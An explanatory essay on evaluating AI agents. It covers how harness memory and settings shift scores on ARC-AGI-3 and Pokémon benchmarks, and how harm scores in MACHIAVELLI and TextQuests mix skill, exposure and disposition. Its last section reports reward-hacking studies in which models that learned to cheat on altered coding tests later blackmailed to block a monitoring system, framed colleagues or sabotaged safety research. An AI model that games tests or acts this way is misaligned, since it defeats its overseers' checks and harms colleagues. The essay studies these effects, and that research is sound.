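| Zero-shot, with history | 100% | 100% |

If the left door is always safe, a value-learning agent's estimates in scene 5 settle at 10 for left and 0 for right. The agent doesn't need the clue because its weights already contain the answer. If the safe door changes, each door is safe in half of the plays, so both estimates settle around 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, and more practice won't help.

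The zero-shot agent's 50% is an average over many such games, and the left door is safe in half of them. In a single game, a model that tends to pick the first option could score 100% or 0% without any information about the doors. Researchers can check for this tendency by changing the order of the options.

Showing both agents only the current scene doesn't give them equal memory. When the safe door never changes, this rule doesn't lower the trained agent's success rate, but it halves the zero-shot agent's. The MACHIAVELLI harness applied the same rule to both agents, in games whose scenes people had written in advance.

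The rule can reverse a ranking. Suppose a longer game has ten decisions, each with a clue in an earlier scene. The right answer never changes for seven of them and changes at random for the other three. Without history, the trained agent averages 8.5 correct decisions (7 + 3 × 0.5), and the zero-shot agent averages 5. A zero-shot agent with history can get all ten right. To test both agents with history, researchers would have to include it when training the reinforcement-learning agent, because a DRRN trained without earlier scenes would not have learned to use them.

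### Forms of memory

History can reach an agent in several forms. The third column applies each of them to scene 5 of the two-door game.

| Form | What it preserves | Is the gardener's clue still there? | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacked frames | The last few observations, unchanged | With five scenes, yes; with four, no | Larger input; anything older disappears |
| Recurrent state | A list of numbers that the network updates at every step | If training taught the network to keep it | More training; people can't easily read it |
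| Full transcript | Every observation and action | Yes, word for word | A context that grows with every step, much of it irrelevant |
| Self-written notes | Whatever the model chose to write down | If the model noted it before it saw the doors | Extra output; omissions and errors |
| Compaction | A summary of older messages, with recent ones in full | If the summary includes it | Extra processing; lost detail |
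| Retained reasoning | The model's private reasoning from earlier steps, including plans | If the model reasoned about it | Longer context; often hidden from researchers |

Stacked frames are enough when the missing information is recent. A single image from a tennis game shows where the ball is, and two show which way it is moving. Longer gaps call for a recurrent state, which is a list of numbers that the network updates with each new observation. *The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition entry whose designers trained a recurrent network with PPO to play Pokémon Emerald. They also gave it 38 binary values recording which milestones and places it had reached, so it didn't have to learn to remember them.

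Giving an agent the full transcript requires no training, but the model has to process many more tokens. If each scene takes 200 tokens and the harness sends the whole history at every step, the model processes about a million tokens over 100 steps, compared with 20,000 if it gets only the current scene. Providers can reduce the computation by caching text that the model has already processed, but the context still has a maximum length.

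Karten and colleagues' harness shortens the context by compacting the history, typically after about 20 turns. It keeps the model's replies and summaries of its actions, discards old descriptions of the game, and stores discoveries such as locations and characters in a separate knowledge base. In the two-door game, this harness would preserve the clue only if the model had mentioned it in a reply or saved it as a discovery.

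A longer history isn't always better. Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned a language model to judge its progress at each step and decide whether to keep the latest observation. It completed 81.0% of tasks across eight environments, which they report as 23.9% better than the best earlier models that used the full history. It also took an average of 9.5 steps instead of 13.0. All the models learned from the same example plays, but the new method also taught the model to choose actions that advanced the task, so the shorter history explains only part of the gain.

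### GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses

The form of memory can change a language model's score more than a new generation of models does. This is especially clear on ARC-AGI-3, whose puzzle games come without instructions, so a model has to discover the rules by playing and then remember them. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ARC Prize's paper on the finished benchmark, reports that the games avoid language and external knowledge and that people can solve all of them.

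In July 2026, OpenAI objected to ARC Prize's test of its model GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argues for retaining the model's reasoning and compacting its history. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%* (2026) that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and deleted the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. The model could see its past actions and brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again at each step.

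With both settings on, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as many output tokens. It also completed all six levels of one game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had solved any level after the first.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% with an official 30.2% for Claude Opus 5, from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. That comparison is doubtful because OpenAI's test and the official one probably used different sets of games. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% when OpenAI ran it with the official harness, but its official score was 7.8%. The rise from 13.3% to 38.3% is better evidence because it compares the same model in what appears to be the same test.

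ARC Prize later added a second harness. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026, reports results for OpenAI's next flagship model with both. The Standard harness lets the model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's own context management, which retains the model's reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations. ARC Prize ran both at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts:

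| Reasoning effort | Standard: score | Provider Adapter: score | Standard: cost | Provider Adapter: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

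The best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort levels. At maximum effort in both harnesses, the gap is 35.9 percentage points. The model is the same, so this gap comes from the harness, although the test can't separate the effects of retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize's policy is one run per result, so differences of a point or two may be due to chance. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, also reports that ARC Prize revised five metrics after the launch, so early accounts may contain different numbers.

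Reasoning effort made a large difference only with the Standard harness, where scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%. This is partly because the Provider Adapter scores were already close to the maximum. More reasoning may also have compensated for poor memory by letting the model work out again what it had failed to write down, but that wouldn't explain why the model scored twice as high with no reasoning as with low effort.

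Better memory also lowered the cost at every effort level. In games the model solved with both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens with the Provider Adapter. Cutting a model's memory to save money may therefore cost more and produce a worse result.

The model had memory under the Standard harness, and it took precise notes. For example, it recorded the player's position, load and direction as "P=(24,20), empty, facing west". But it had to decide what to write down while it was still discovering the rules. The gardener's clue in scene 1 presents the same difficulty.

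ARC Prize publishes both scores because they measure different things. The Standard harness shows how models compare when they all use the same minimal interface, which ARC Prize believes should be enough for a future artificial general intelligence. The Provider Adapter shows how well a model performs with the features its provider designed for it.

### Observations, tools and thinking time in Pokémon

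Harnesses differ in more than memory. In spring 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had got nearly twice as far in a Pokémon game as Anthropic's Claude, using roughly 68,000 actions to Claude's 215,000. *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* explains why this didn't settle which model played better. Gemini received more detailed screen labels and a text map, while Claude arguably had the better pathfinding tool. The developer of Gemini's harness, who was still changing it during the run, credited Gemini's greater success to a better framework and asked people not to treat his project as a benchmark.

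Karten and colleagues created the PokéAgent Challenge partly to make such comparisons possible. They describe a harness along five dimensions:

| Dimension | What it covers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| State representation | What the agent receives about the game | A screen image, or an image with a map and inventory |
| Tools | What it can do besides pressing buttons | Pathfinding, running code |
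| Memory | What it keeps from earlier steps | A context window, notes, a knowledge base |
| Feedback | How it finds out that an action failed | The next screen, or a second model that reviews its decisions |
| Fine-tuning | Whether training adjusted the weights for the game | None in the language-model systems they list |

One part of the challenge was a race to beat the first gym leader, an early opponent in Pokémon Emerald. Karten and colleagues found that leading models completed effectively 0% of the route without a harness (modules for perception, memory, planning and action). The models wandered, repeated failed actions or got stuck in dialogue. With the organisers' full harness, all five models tested could make progress, and Gemini 3 Flash finished in about 2 hours 24 minutes. General-purpose coding harnesses such as Claude Code did worse with the same underlying models because the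 agents lost track of how far they had got.

These results come from models available by early 2026, and later models may need less help. The results still show that a minimal interface can hide differences between agents. If every model scores 0%, the test can't distinguish a model that would finish if it had a few notes from one that would fail with any harness.

Extra information doesn't always help, though. When the organisers gave their agent access to a Pokémon wiki, it sometimes performed worse because it found contradictory facts or advice for a different version of the game. They left the wiki out of their final harness.

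Thinking time falls outside the five dimensions, but it affected both parts of the challenge. In the other part, agents fought Pokémon battles against each other. The usual limit of 60 to 90 seconds per turn was too short for language models, which sometimes switched to simpler fallback methods or ran out of time and lost. The organisers therefore added an Extended Timer that allows almost unlimited thinking. The longer limit does not slow an ordinary trained network, whose calculation takes about the same time at every turn.

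Agents may think for different lengths of time even when they all have a longer timer. On the Extended Timer leaderboard, GPT-5.2 produced an average of 4,270 output tokens per turn and cost $1.25 per game. Gemini 3.1 Pro produced 54 recorded tokens per turn, cost $0.07 and ranked higher.

In the race, by contrast, the game kept running while the agents thought:

| Player | Method | Time to finish |
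|---|---|---|
| Heatz | A language model wrote scripts, which then trained a neural network | 40 min 13 s |
| Hamburg PokéRunners | PPO with a recurrent state | 1 h 14 min 43 s |
| Average human | | 1 h 22 min 5 s |
| Anthonys | Language model with pathfinding | 1 h 29 min 17 s |
| Deepest | Language model with pathfinding, notes and a guidebook | 2 h 4 min 29 s |

Heatz finished three times as fast as Deepest but took 1,608 actions to Deepest's 649. Heatz needed about 1.5 seconds per action and Deepest about 11.5. If the game had paused between actions, as in earlier Pokémon projects with language models, the number of actions would have been the natural measure and Deepest would have won.

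Tools affect how many actions an agent is counted as taking. The challenge counts one action each time an agent outputs button presses, so a whole route from a pathfinding tool may count as one action. An agent without the tool might need twenty actions for the same walk. Researchers who match agents by environment steps therefore need to define a step by what happens in the game, such as one button press.

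### The same interface or the best one for each agent?

A single interface for all agents prevents developers from building their own solutions into the harness. The Decoder describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar ARC-AGI-3 game with a hand-made harness and 0% on an unfamiliar game. The 97.1% mostly reflected what people had worked out about the familiar game. Tools can have a similar effect. When ARC Prize let GPT-6 Astra run code, the model wrote its own maze solver and other game-specific programs. ARC Prize treats those results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, since the people who set the human baseline had no code interpreter.

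A single interface may suit some agents much better than others, which is the argument against using one. ARC Prize's original harness removed the reasoning that GPT-5.6 Sol relied on. The Decoder considers it an open question whether ARC Prize reached the model through an older interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface already had. If so, the comparison would have been unfair to OpenAI.

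François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, proposed a compromise in response to OpenAI's results. He would bar harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but allow general settings available to every customer. He conceded that using different settings for different providers creates "a potential parity issue", but found this acceptable if testers clearly report the settings and the cost.

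This rule works for comparisons between language models but not for comparisons with a trained agent. Training on the test game is as specific to the benchmark as a hand-made harness, so the rule would exclude the DRRN. The two kinds of agent also can't share every detail of an interface. The PPO agent in the Pokémon race received small greyscale images, coordinates and its list of milestones, and couldn't have read a written instruction.

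Researchers can give both agents the same information, even if the format differs. If the language model's transcript contains the gardener's clue, the trained agent should have a recurrent state or a stack of scenes long enough to include it, and should train with that memory. If one agent receives exact coordinates, the other should receive them too, in words if necessary. The agents may still differ in how well they use the information, but unequal access would no longer explain a gap in their scores.

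Running each agent with and without history would also show how much each one's performance depends on memory. In the two-door game with a fixed safe door, history adds 50 percentage points for the zero-shot agent and nothing for the trained one. A claim about the two kinds of agent should rest more on the results with history, because a zero-shot agent cannot use what it has just learned without it. The game should also pause while either agent thinks, unless the claim is about play in real time.

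A harness that starts empty could reduce the influence of its designers. *Continual Harness* (Karten) describes one in which the model stores its own memories, writes reusable skills and revises its prompt while it plays. The model started Pokémon Red and Emerald without hand-made tools or earlier memories and still reached some of the milestones. Everything in such a memory comes from the model's pretraining or its own play, so researchers can count the steps that produced it as practice.

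## When does a higher harm score mean a more harmful kind of agent?

Two agents with the same practice and memory can get different harm scores even if neither is more inclined to do harm. A harm score counts harmful acts, and that count depends partly on how well the agent plays, how long it survives, what its goal is and which game it is in. People who ask whether a kind of agent is harmful usually want to know its *disposition*, meaning how readily it chooses a harmful act when it has a harmless alternative and understands the difference.

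Safety researchers often call an agent's tendency to act harmfully its propensity. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) separates assessments of propensity from those of capability, or what a system is able to do. A count of harmful acts depends on both, but Phan and colleagues say the harm score in their TextQuests benchmark measures an agent's "overall tendency" to perform harmful actions.

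### Skill

Suppose two agents aim only for points. Each plays ten scenes, and every scene offers one harmful and one harmless choice. The skilled agent picks the choice worth more points 95% of the time, and the weak agent does so 55% of the time. A harm score of 100 corresponds to the five harmful acts that a random agent commits on average.

| Agent | Harm pays more in 8 of 10 scenes | Harm pays more in 2 of 10 scenes |
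|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 7.7 harmful acts, score 154 | 2.3 harmful acts, score 46 |
| Weak | 5.3 harmful acts, score 106 | 4.7 harmful acts, score 94 |

In the first game, for example, the skilled agent commits 8 × 0.95 + 2 × 0.05 = 7.7 harmful acts. Both agents are equally indifferent to harm, but the skilled one looks far worse in one game and far better in the other. The 30 MACHIAVELLI games resemble the first game because Pan and colleagues selected them for the link between points and harm. A harm score in these games partly measures how good the agent is at finding points.

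TextQuests provides some evidence of this effect in language models that see their full game history. Phan and colleagues ran 22 models on 25 text adventures, once without help and once with the games' official hint booklets in the context. Their harm score is the total severity of the harmful acts in a playthrough, averaged over the games and not scaled to a random agent. With the hints, every model made more progress, and 15 of the 22 had higher harm scores. GPT-5's progress rose from 37.8% to 70.0% and its harm score from 17.2 to 21.8.

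Harm rose more often in the models that the hints helped most. Nine models gained at least 20 percentage points of progress, and harm rose in eight of them. It rose in seven of the other 13. Each model had the same weights in both runs, so training can't explain the change. But Phan and colleagues ran each model only once per condition, and a hint might recommend a harmful act directly, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of skill.

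### Survival and exposure

An agent's *exposure* is the number of occasions on which it could have done harm. Suppose two agents each do harm in one scene out of ten. One dies after 40 scenes and the other survives for 100, so they commit 4 and 10 harmful acts. If the random agent averages 5 harmful acts, their harm scores are 80 and 200.

Phan and colleagues tested five models with limits of both 500 and 800 steps. These are the results without hints, with the rates calculated on the assumption that every play reached the limit:

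| Model | Harm, 500 steps | Harm, 800 steps | Per 100 steps, shorter play | Per 100 steps, longer play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 17.2 | 26.2 | 3.4 | 3.3 |
| o3 | 18.7 | 25.4 | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.0 | 26.9 | 3.2 | 3.4 |
| GPT-5 mini | 12.0 | 17.6 | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15.9 | 39.8 | 3.2 | 5.0 |

Total harm rose for all five models, but harm per step barely changed or fell slightly for four of them, so most of their extra harm came from playing longer. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the second-lowest total after 500 steps and the highest after 800, while its progress rose only from 23.2% to 25.4%. Its harm per step was higher in the longer play, so dividing by the number of steps would not have removed this difference.

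Exposure may also explain part of the replication's main result. The trained agent scored between 30% and 97% above random play on all 15 individual measures, which range from money to trespassing. Longer plays would tend to produce this pattern because every count has more time to grow. Mujtaba and colleagues noticed that agents sometimes loop between scenes, which changes the length of a play, but their tables don't include play lengths. If the trained agent's plays were 60% longer than the random agent's, the two would have had about the same number of violations per scene.

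Mujtaba and colleagues offer another explanation for the large differences between games: the games tie points to unethical behaviour. Both explanations could be right, and knowing the average number of scenes per play would help to distinguish their effects.

### Instructions and safety training

A model's instructions can also raise its harm score. The replication's base prompt tells the language model to complete achievements and maximise points. Its ethical prompt tells the model to be kind, not to lie, steal or harm others, and not to be power-hungry, then asks which action best fits that behaviour. It doesn't mention points or list achievements. A difference in harm between the two prompts could therefore come from the moral rules or the missing goal. A model that does more harm under the base prompt may simply be following a stronger instruction to score points.

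The DRRN's reward plays a similar role to such an instruction. Companies usually train chat models to avoid harmful responses, but the standard DRRN has no such training. If a chat model does less harm than a DRRN, this safety training may be the reason, and a DRRN trained to avoid harm might do equally well.

### Three claims about harm

Whether skill or exposure distorts a comparison depends on which claim the researcher wants to support.

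| Claim | What to hold fixed | What may differ |
|---|---|---|
| This system does more harm in use | The tasks, the conditions and the amount of use | Everything about the systems, including skill and memory |
| Reward training raises harm | The starting weights, games, instructions, harness and any safety training | The training on reward and whatever it changes |
| This kind of agent is more disposed to harm | The scenes, instructions, skill, knowledge of consequences and safety training | The kind of agent |

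If a claim is about harm in use, the result should include the effects of skill and exposure, because an agent that does more damage by working for longer or reaching more sensitive systems has still done more damage. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) makes the related argument that estimating the likelihood of harm requires assessing both a system's dangerous capabilities and its propensity to use them.

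Researchers should not adjust for skill when they measure how reward training affects harm, because training may increase harm by teaching an agent which harmful acts earn reward and how to carry them out. An experiment that retrains one model would include this effect while keeping the starting point the same.

A claim about disposition is the hardest to support. Researchers would have to present both kinds of agent with the same choices and check that each understood them. They would also need several agents of each kind, because one DRRN design and one language model can't represent all trained agents and all language models. The replication's comparison with a language model doesn't meet these conditions.

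### Four ways to measure harm

Researchers can report harm in at least four ways:

- *Harm per play* is the total harm divided by the number of plays.
- *Harm per opportunity* is the number of harmful choices divided by the number of scenes that offered both a harmful and a harmless choice.
- *Harm at equal reward* is the average harm of agents, or of plays, with the same number of points.
- The *reward-harm frontier* is the set of agents that no other agent beats. One agent beats another if it does at least as well on both reward and harm and better on one.

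Harm per play is the natural measure for a claim about how much harm an agent does in use, provided that a play resembles a unit of use. It can mislead about the agent's disposition to harm because it rises with exposure and, in games that reward harm, with skill.

Measuring harm per opportunity removes some of the effect of exposure, but an agent partly chooses its own opportunities. Suppose one agent joins a gang of burglars, gets 40 chances to steal and takes 10. Another refuses to join, gets two chances and takes one. The first agent's rate is 25% and the second's is 50%, although the first stole ten times as often and chose to join the gang.

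The denominator should also leave out forced violations. Mujtaba and colleagues report that in some MACHIAVELLI scenes every choice involves a violation. The oracle agent they tested reads the benchmark's labels and picks the choice that minimises one type of harm, but it still scored 34 for deception and 30 for killing. Forced choices are one likely reason. Another is that the oracle may choose scene by scene, without planning a route that avoids bad situations.

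### The problem with equal reward

Comparing agents with equal points seems to control for skill, and it can be informative when the agents are otherwise alike. In TextQuests without hints, Grok 4 and o3 made almost the same progress, 31.2% and 30.9%, but had harm totals of 30.4 and 18.7. With hints, the figures were 61.4% and 60.4% for progress, and 31.4 and 17.2 for harm. Both models used the same harness and had the same step limit, so neither progress nor exposure obviously explains the gap in harm. The gap appeared both with and without hints, which makes chance a less likely cause. This is better evidence of different dispositions than the gap between a DRRN and a language model, though Grok 4 and o3 may have taken different routes through the games.

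The method is riskier when one agent has trained for reward, because reward is itself a result of training. Suppose trained agents earn 20 points through good play and untrained agents earn 10. In each group, half of the agents also steal twice, for 5 points per theft:

| Group | Agents that never steal | Agents that steal twice |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | 20 points | 30 points |
| Untrained | 10 points | 20 points |

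If a researcher compared only agents with 20 points, the trained agents would be honest and the untrained ones would be thieves. Training would appear to prevent theft, although it had no effect on it. This happens because both skill and theft earn points, so among agents with the same points, those with less skill must have gained more from theft.

Comparing agents at equal reward can also remove part of the effect the researcher wants to measure, if an agent does more harm because it learned in training to earn points through crime. An early checkpoint of the DRRN might match the language model's 12.84 points, but its harm score would not measure how much harm a fully trained agent does.

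### Trained agents with a penalty

The replication includes agents that earned similar points but did very different amounts of harm. These are the averages over its ten games:

| Agent | Points | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Trained, reward only | 29.67 | 162.05 |
| Trained, with an ethical penalty | 27.65 | 105.70 |
| Trained, half steered | 15.6 | 100.1 |
| Trained, fully steered | 11.9 | 94.7 |
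| Language model, base prompt | 12.84 | 103.58 |
| Language model, ethical prompt | 12.39 | 96.98 |
| Random | 11.98 | 100 |

The penalised agent is a DRRN with what Pan and colleagues called an artificial conscience. A language-model classifier predicts whether each choice is immoral, hurts others or seeks power. During training, the algorithm lowers the estimated value of a choice that the classifier considers harmful:

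Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − λ × [harm prediction for a in s > γ]

The square brackets again equal 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one, γ is the threshold, and λ sets the size of the penalty. At the ferry dock, the trained agent's estimates were 9 for stealing the ticket and 3.6 for buying one. If the classifier flags the theft, the agent buys the ticket only when the penalty is above 5.4.

The penalised and reward-only agents used the same basic training method. The penalised agent scored 93% as many points as the reward-only agent, but its excess of violations over random play was 91% smaller. Reinforcement learning on a game's points therefore doesn't determine an agent's harm score, even when the games tend to reward harm.

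The penalty also narrows the gap between the trained agent and the language model. Without it, the trained agent's violation score was 58 points above that of the language model with the base prompt. With it, the gap was only 2 points, and the trained agent still earned more than twice as many points as the language model. Someone who compared only the penalised agent and the language model would have little reason to call trained agents the more harmful kind. The comparison therefore depends heavily on whether the DRRN receives a harm penalty, though this doesn't show that safety training explains the language model's score.

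The penalised agent still scored well above random play on some types of harm, including non-physical harm (124) and unfairness (121). Mujtaba and colleagues don't report how much its scores varied between games, so the precise size of the improvement is uncertain.

### Steering an agent after training

Mujtaba and colleagues wanted to reduce harm without retraining the agent. They mixed the preferences of their classifiers, one for each type of harm, with those of the DRRN:

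π(a) = (1 − α) × P_RL(a) + α × P_attribute(a)

P_RL is the probability of each choice based on the DRRN's estimates, and P_attribute is its probability based on the classifier. The weight α runs from 0, where only P_RL counts, to 1, where only P_attribute does. At the ferry dock, the DRRN's estimates of 9 and 3.6 give a 99.5% chance of stealing. If the classifier gives stealing a 5% chance, an agent with α at 0.5 steals about 52% of the time.

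The half-steered agent had about as many violations as random play. Mujtaba and colleagues consider steering comparable to the training-time penalty. That is fair for violations, but the half-steered agent earned 15.6 points, compared with 27.65 for the penalised agent. The advantage of steering is that a user can change the target without retraining the agent.

Each steered agent tried to avoid only one type of harm, and the totals in the table average over these agents. The effects on the targeted types were larger. With full steering, killing fell to 50 and intending harm to 47.

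The researchers also steered the reward-only agent *towards* harm, again one type at a time. The results show how easily a fall in harm can be mistaken for better behaviour:

| Weight α | Away from harm: points | Away from harm: violations | Towards harm: points | Towards harm: violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no steering) | 29.67 | 162.05 | 29.67 | 162.05 |
| 0.2 | 19.2 | 106.0 | 19.3 | 107.8 |
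| 0.4 | 16.7 | 101.8 | 17.1 | 109.3 |
| 0.6 | 14.9 | 99.0 | 15.6 | 109.8 |
| 0.8 | 13.0 | 96.4 | 14.4 | 109.8 |

At a weight of 0.2, steering the agent away from harm lowered its violation score by 56 points, and steering it towards harm lowered the score by 54. Almost all of the reduction therefore occurred regardless of direction, probably because steering disrupted what the agent had learned. On the ferry's deck, for example, neither joining the card game nor going to sleep is theft, so a theft classifier would score them equally. Steering at this weight would make an agent that otherwise always joined the game do so only 90% of the time. Similar deviations in many scenes would take the agent off its best route, which in these games included much of the harm. They could also break loops and shorten plays. Converting the DRRN's estimates into probabilities may have added to the disruption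 if the estimates were close together.

The direction of steering greatly changed the scores for the targeted types of harm. At a weight of 0.8, agents scored 71 for deception when steered away from it and 159 when steered towards it. For physical harm, the scores were 75 and 146. Average points across all the targets were 13.0 when steering away and 14.4 when steering towards. The same trained weights can therefore produce less harm than random play or much more, with nearly the same average reward.

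The reward-only agent is on the reward-harm frontier because it has the most points, and the penalised agent is on it because no other agent has as many points with as few violations. The agent steered away from harm at a weight of 0.2 is not on the frontier, because it has fewer points and slightly more violations than the penalised agent.

The frontier can mislead when differences are small. In the table of seven agents, the language model with the ethical prompt is on the frontier because no other agent has both more points and fewer violations. It drops off when we add the agent steered away from harm at 0.8, which is 0.6 points better on each measure. A kind of agent is also more likely to reach the frontier if researchers try more settings for it. Mujtaba and colleagues tested the DRRN with a penalty and many steering weights, but tested the language model with only four prompts.

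### Restrained or unskilled?

A language model would do less harm than the reward-only agent if it avoided harm on purpose, or if it couldn't work out how to earn points. Either could be true of the replication's near-random language model.

The ethical prompt included an instruction not to lie, but the model's deception score was 107.99, compared with 107.40 under the base prompt. The spying score rose from 105 to 112, though stealing fell from 91 to 80. Much less deception was possible, since the oracle agent scored 34 for deception when it tried to avoid it and still earned slightly more points than random play. A model that understood the instruction and could apply it would probably have lied less, so lack of skill explains most of these results better than restraint does.

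Killing may be an exception, because the model scored below random play for it under all four prompts, with values from 77 to 92. The model might have avoided the most obvious harm but failed to recognise subtler types, although ten plays in each of ten games are too few to be confident.

Lower harm is stronger evidence of restraint when the agent also makes progress. In Inspect Evals' results, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about a third higher than random play on achievements but slightly lower on violations. Its low violation score is therefore harder to attribute to a general inability to play, though a model with a memory of earlier scenes might find more of the harmful routes to points.

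### Safety scores that track capability

If skill affects harm scores, the scores should change with the models' general capability. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested this for many safety benchmarks. For each of 26 chat models, they combined the scores on 12 capability benchmarks into one number, which captured most of the variation between models. They then calculated this number's rank correlation with each safety score, reversing scales where necessary so that higher always meant safer.

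| Safety measure | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| ETHICS, recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| MACHIAVELLI, power | −46.1% |
| MACHIAVELLI, disutility | −49.9% |
| MACHIAVELLI, violations | −53.0% |
| Sycophancy, repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

More capable models looked safer on ETHICS because they were better at answering its questions. Ren and colleagues use the term safetywashing for presenting such gains in capability as progress in safety. On MACHIAVELLI, more capable models looked more harmful. This correlation could mean that they were more willing to do harm, or that they were better at finding points in games that reward harm.

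Ren and colleagues describe the correlation between MACHIAVELLI scores and capability as low and note that the scores varied little between models. But a correlation of −53% is still large enough to matter when ranking models by harm. Ren and colleagues also suggest that tests of moral knowledge may correlate with capability more than tests of behaviour, but warn against assuming this without measuring it.

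Later benchmarks with newer models show weaker relationships between capability and harm scores. *PropensityBench* (2025) found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and a widely used measure of general language ability. In *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 lower on the harm average, where higher is safer. These results make it unsafe to apply one general correction for capability to every harm score, though they don't overturn the MACHIAVELLI correlation, because the benchmarks test different behaviours. Even a correlation of zero would not show that a benchmark measures disposition, since a poorly designed test could also produce it.

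Comparing models of similar capability is more useful. *VirtualCrime* (2026), which places models in simulated crimes, found that Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out each turn almost equally well but differed widely in their propensity for excessive harm. It warns that a model that seems safer only because it lacks a dangerous capability may become dangerous with further training or a stronger harness.

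Public rankings can hide these distinctions. The Risk Index described in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* averages harm scores from MACHIAVELLI and TextQuests with scores from four other tests, including tests of resistance to attacks and overconfidence on exam questions. At the time, Gemini 3 Pro ranked first on capability but ninth on risk, while Claude Opus 4.5 ranked second on capability and had the best risk score. Capability alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference in risk between two models that ranked so closely on capability. But the average doesn't show whether the difference came from harmful choices in games or from the other tests, so a claim about harmful choices needs the separate scores.

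## Does training on reward make the same model more harmful?

Researchers can isolate the effect of reward training on harm by training one copy of a language model on reward and comparing it with a copy that had different training or no further training. Comparing a DRRN with a chat model can't isolate this effect.

Most such experiments involve *reward hacking*, earning reward in a way the designers did not intend. For example, a model rewarded when its program passes a set of tests can write a program that works, or one that quits before the tests run and so never fails them. This kind of cheating does little damage by itself. Researchers want to know whether a model that learns to cheat on code also becomes more willing to deceive or hurt people in other situations, which they call *emergent misalignment*.

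### Rewarding a model for cheating

Anthropic reported in 2025 that models that learned to cheat in its own coding tasks went on to misbehave in unrelated tests, as Golechha, Black and Bloom describe in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, mention sabotage of safety research and reasoning about harmful goals among the results. Outsiders cannot repeat it exactly because they have neither the models' weights nor the training tasks, so both groups built open versions of the experiment.

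Jose and Stastny trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on 103 coding problems whose tests they had altered to be wrong. An honest program would fail, but the model could pass by making its program quit early or by writing the expected answers into the code. The prompt hinted at both cheats. As a control, they ran the same training with the loopholes closed. They averaged ten misalignment scores, including how often the model used blackmail to stop its company from installing a monitoring system and how often it framed a colleague to expand its own role. Misalignment rose as the models learned to cheat, but not in runs where they never learned to.

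In a third condition, the training prompt described cheating as acceptable. These models cheated too, but their misalignment scores were close to those of models that had never cheated. The starting weights and the reward were the same, so the harm depended partly on how the training prompt described cheating. But Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from such prompts in the models they tested.

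Jose and Stastny also tried to instil this attitude before reinforcement learning by training the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described cheating as a useful way to find faults. The model then described cheating favourably, but after reinforcement learning its misalignment scores were 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for runs without the documents. The ranges don't overlap, and the p-value of 0.008 is the lowest that a one-sided test can give with four runs against five. The documents had already raised misalignment somewhat before reinforcement learning, so the cheating doesn't explain the whole difference.

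Golechha and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, trained four open models on harder programming problems. The models learned about the cheats from the prompt, from synthetic documents or from both. The control was the same training with the cheats disabled. These are the highest-scoring runs they list for some of the models:

| Model | Source of the cheats | Misaligned responses, average of six tests | Framing a colleague |
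|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B | Prompt | 4.3% | 18% |
| Olmo 32B | Prompt | 6.4% | 27% |
| Olmo 7B | Documents | 12.8% | 65% |
| Olmo 32B | Documents | 6.3% | 25% |
| Olmo 7B | Both | 14.8% | 71% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Both | 2.3% | 0% |

The test about framing a colleague accounts for almost 12 of the 14.8 points in the highest average, and the other five tests average less than 4%. The largest model, GPT-OSS-120B, became significantly less misaligned than its comparison models when it received both the prompt and the documents. Golechha and colleagues conclude that cheating emerged consistently but misalignment did not. They chose most of the tested checkpoints by hand, just after cheating peaked, so the figures don't show how harm would develop with further training.

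One weakness of the controls in these two studies is that a model that can neither cheat nor solve the problems earns little reward, so there are few differences in reward to change its weights. Golechha and colleagues chose problems so hard that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved only about 5% of them, and their algorithm skipped updates when every attempt at a problem earned the same reward. The cheating models therefore probably changed more than the controls, which could explain part of the gap. The same may apply to Jose and Stastny's control if honest programs still failed the altered tests.

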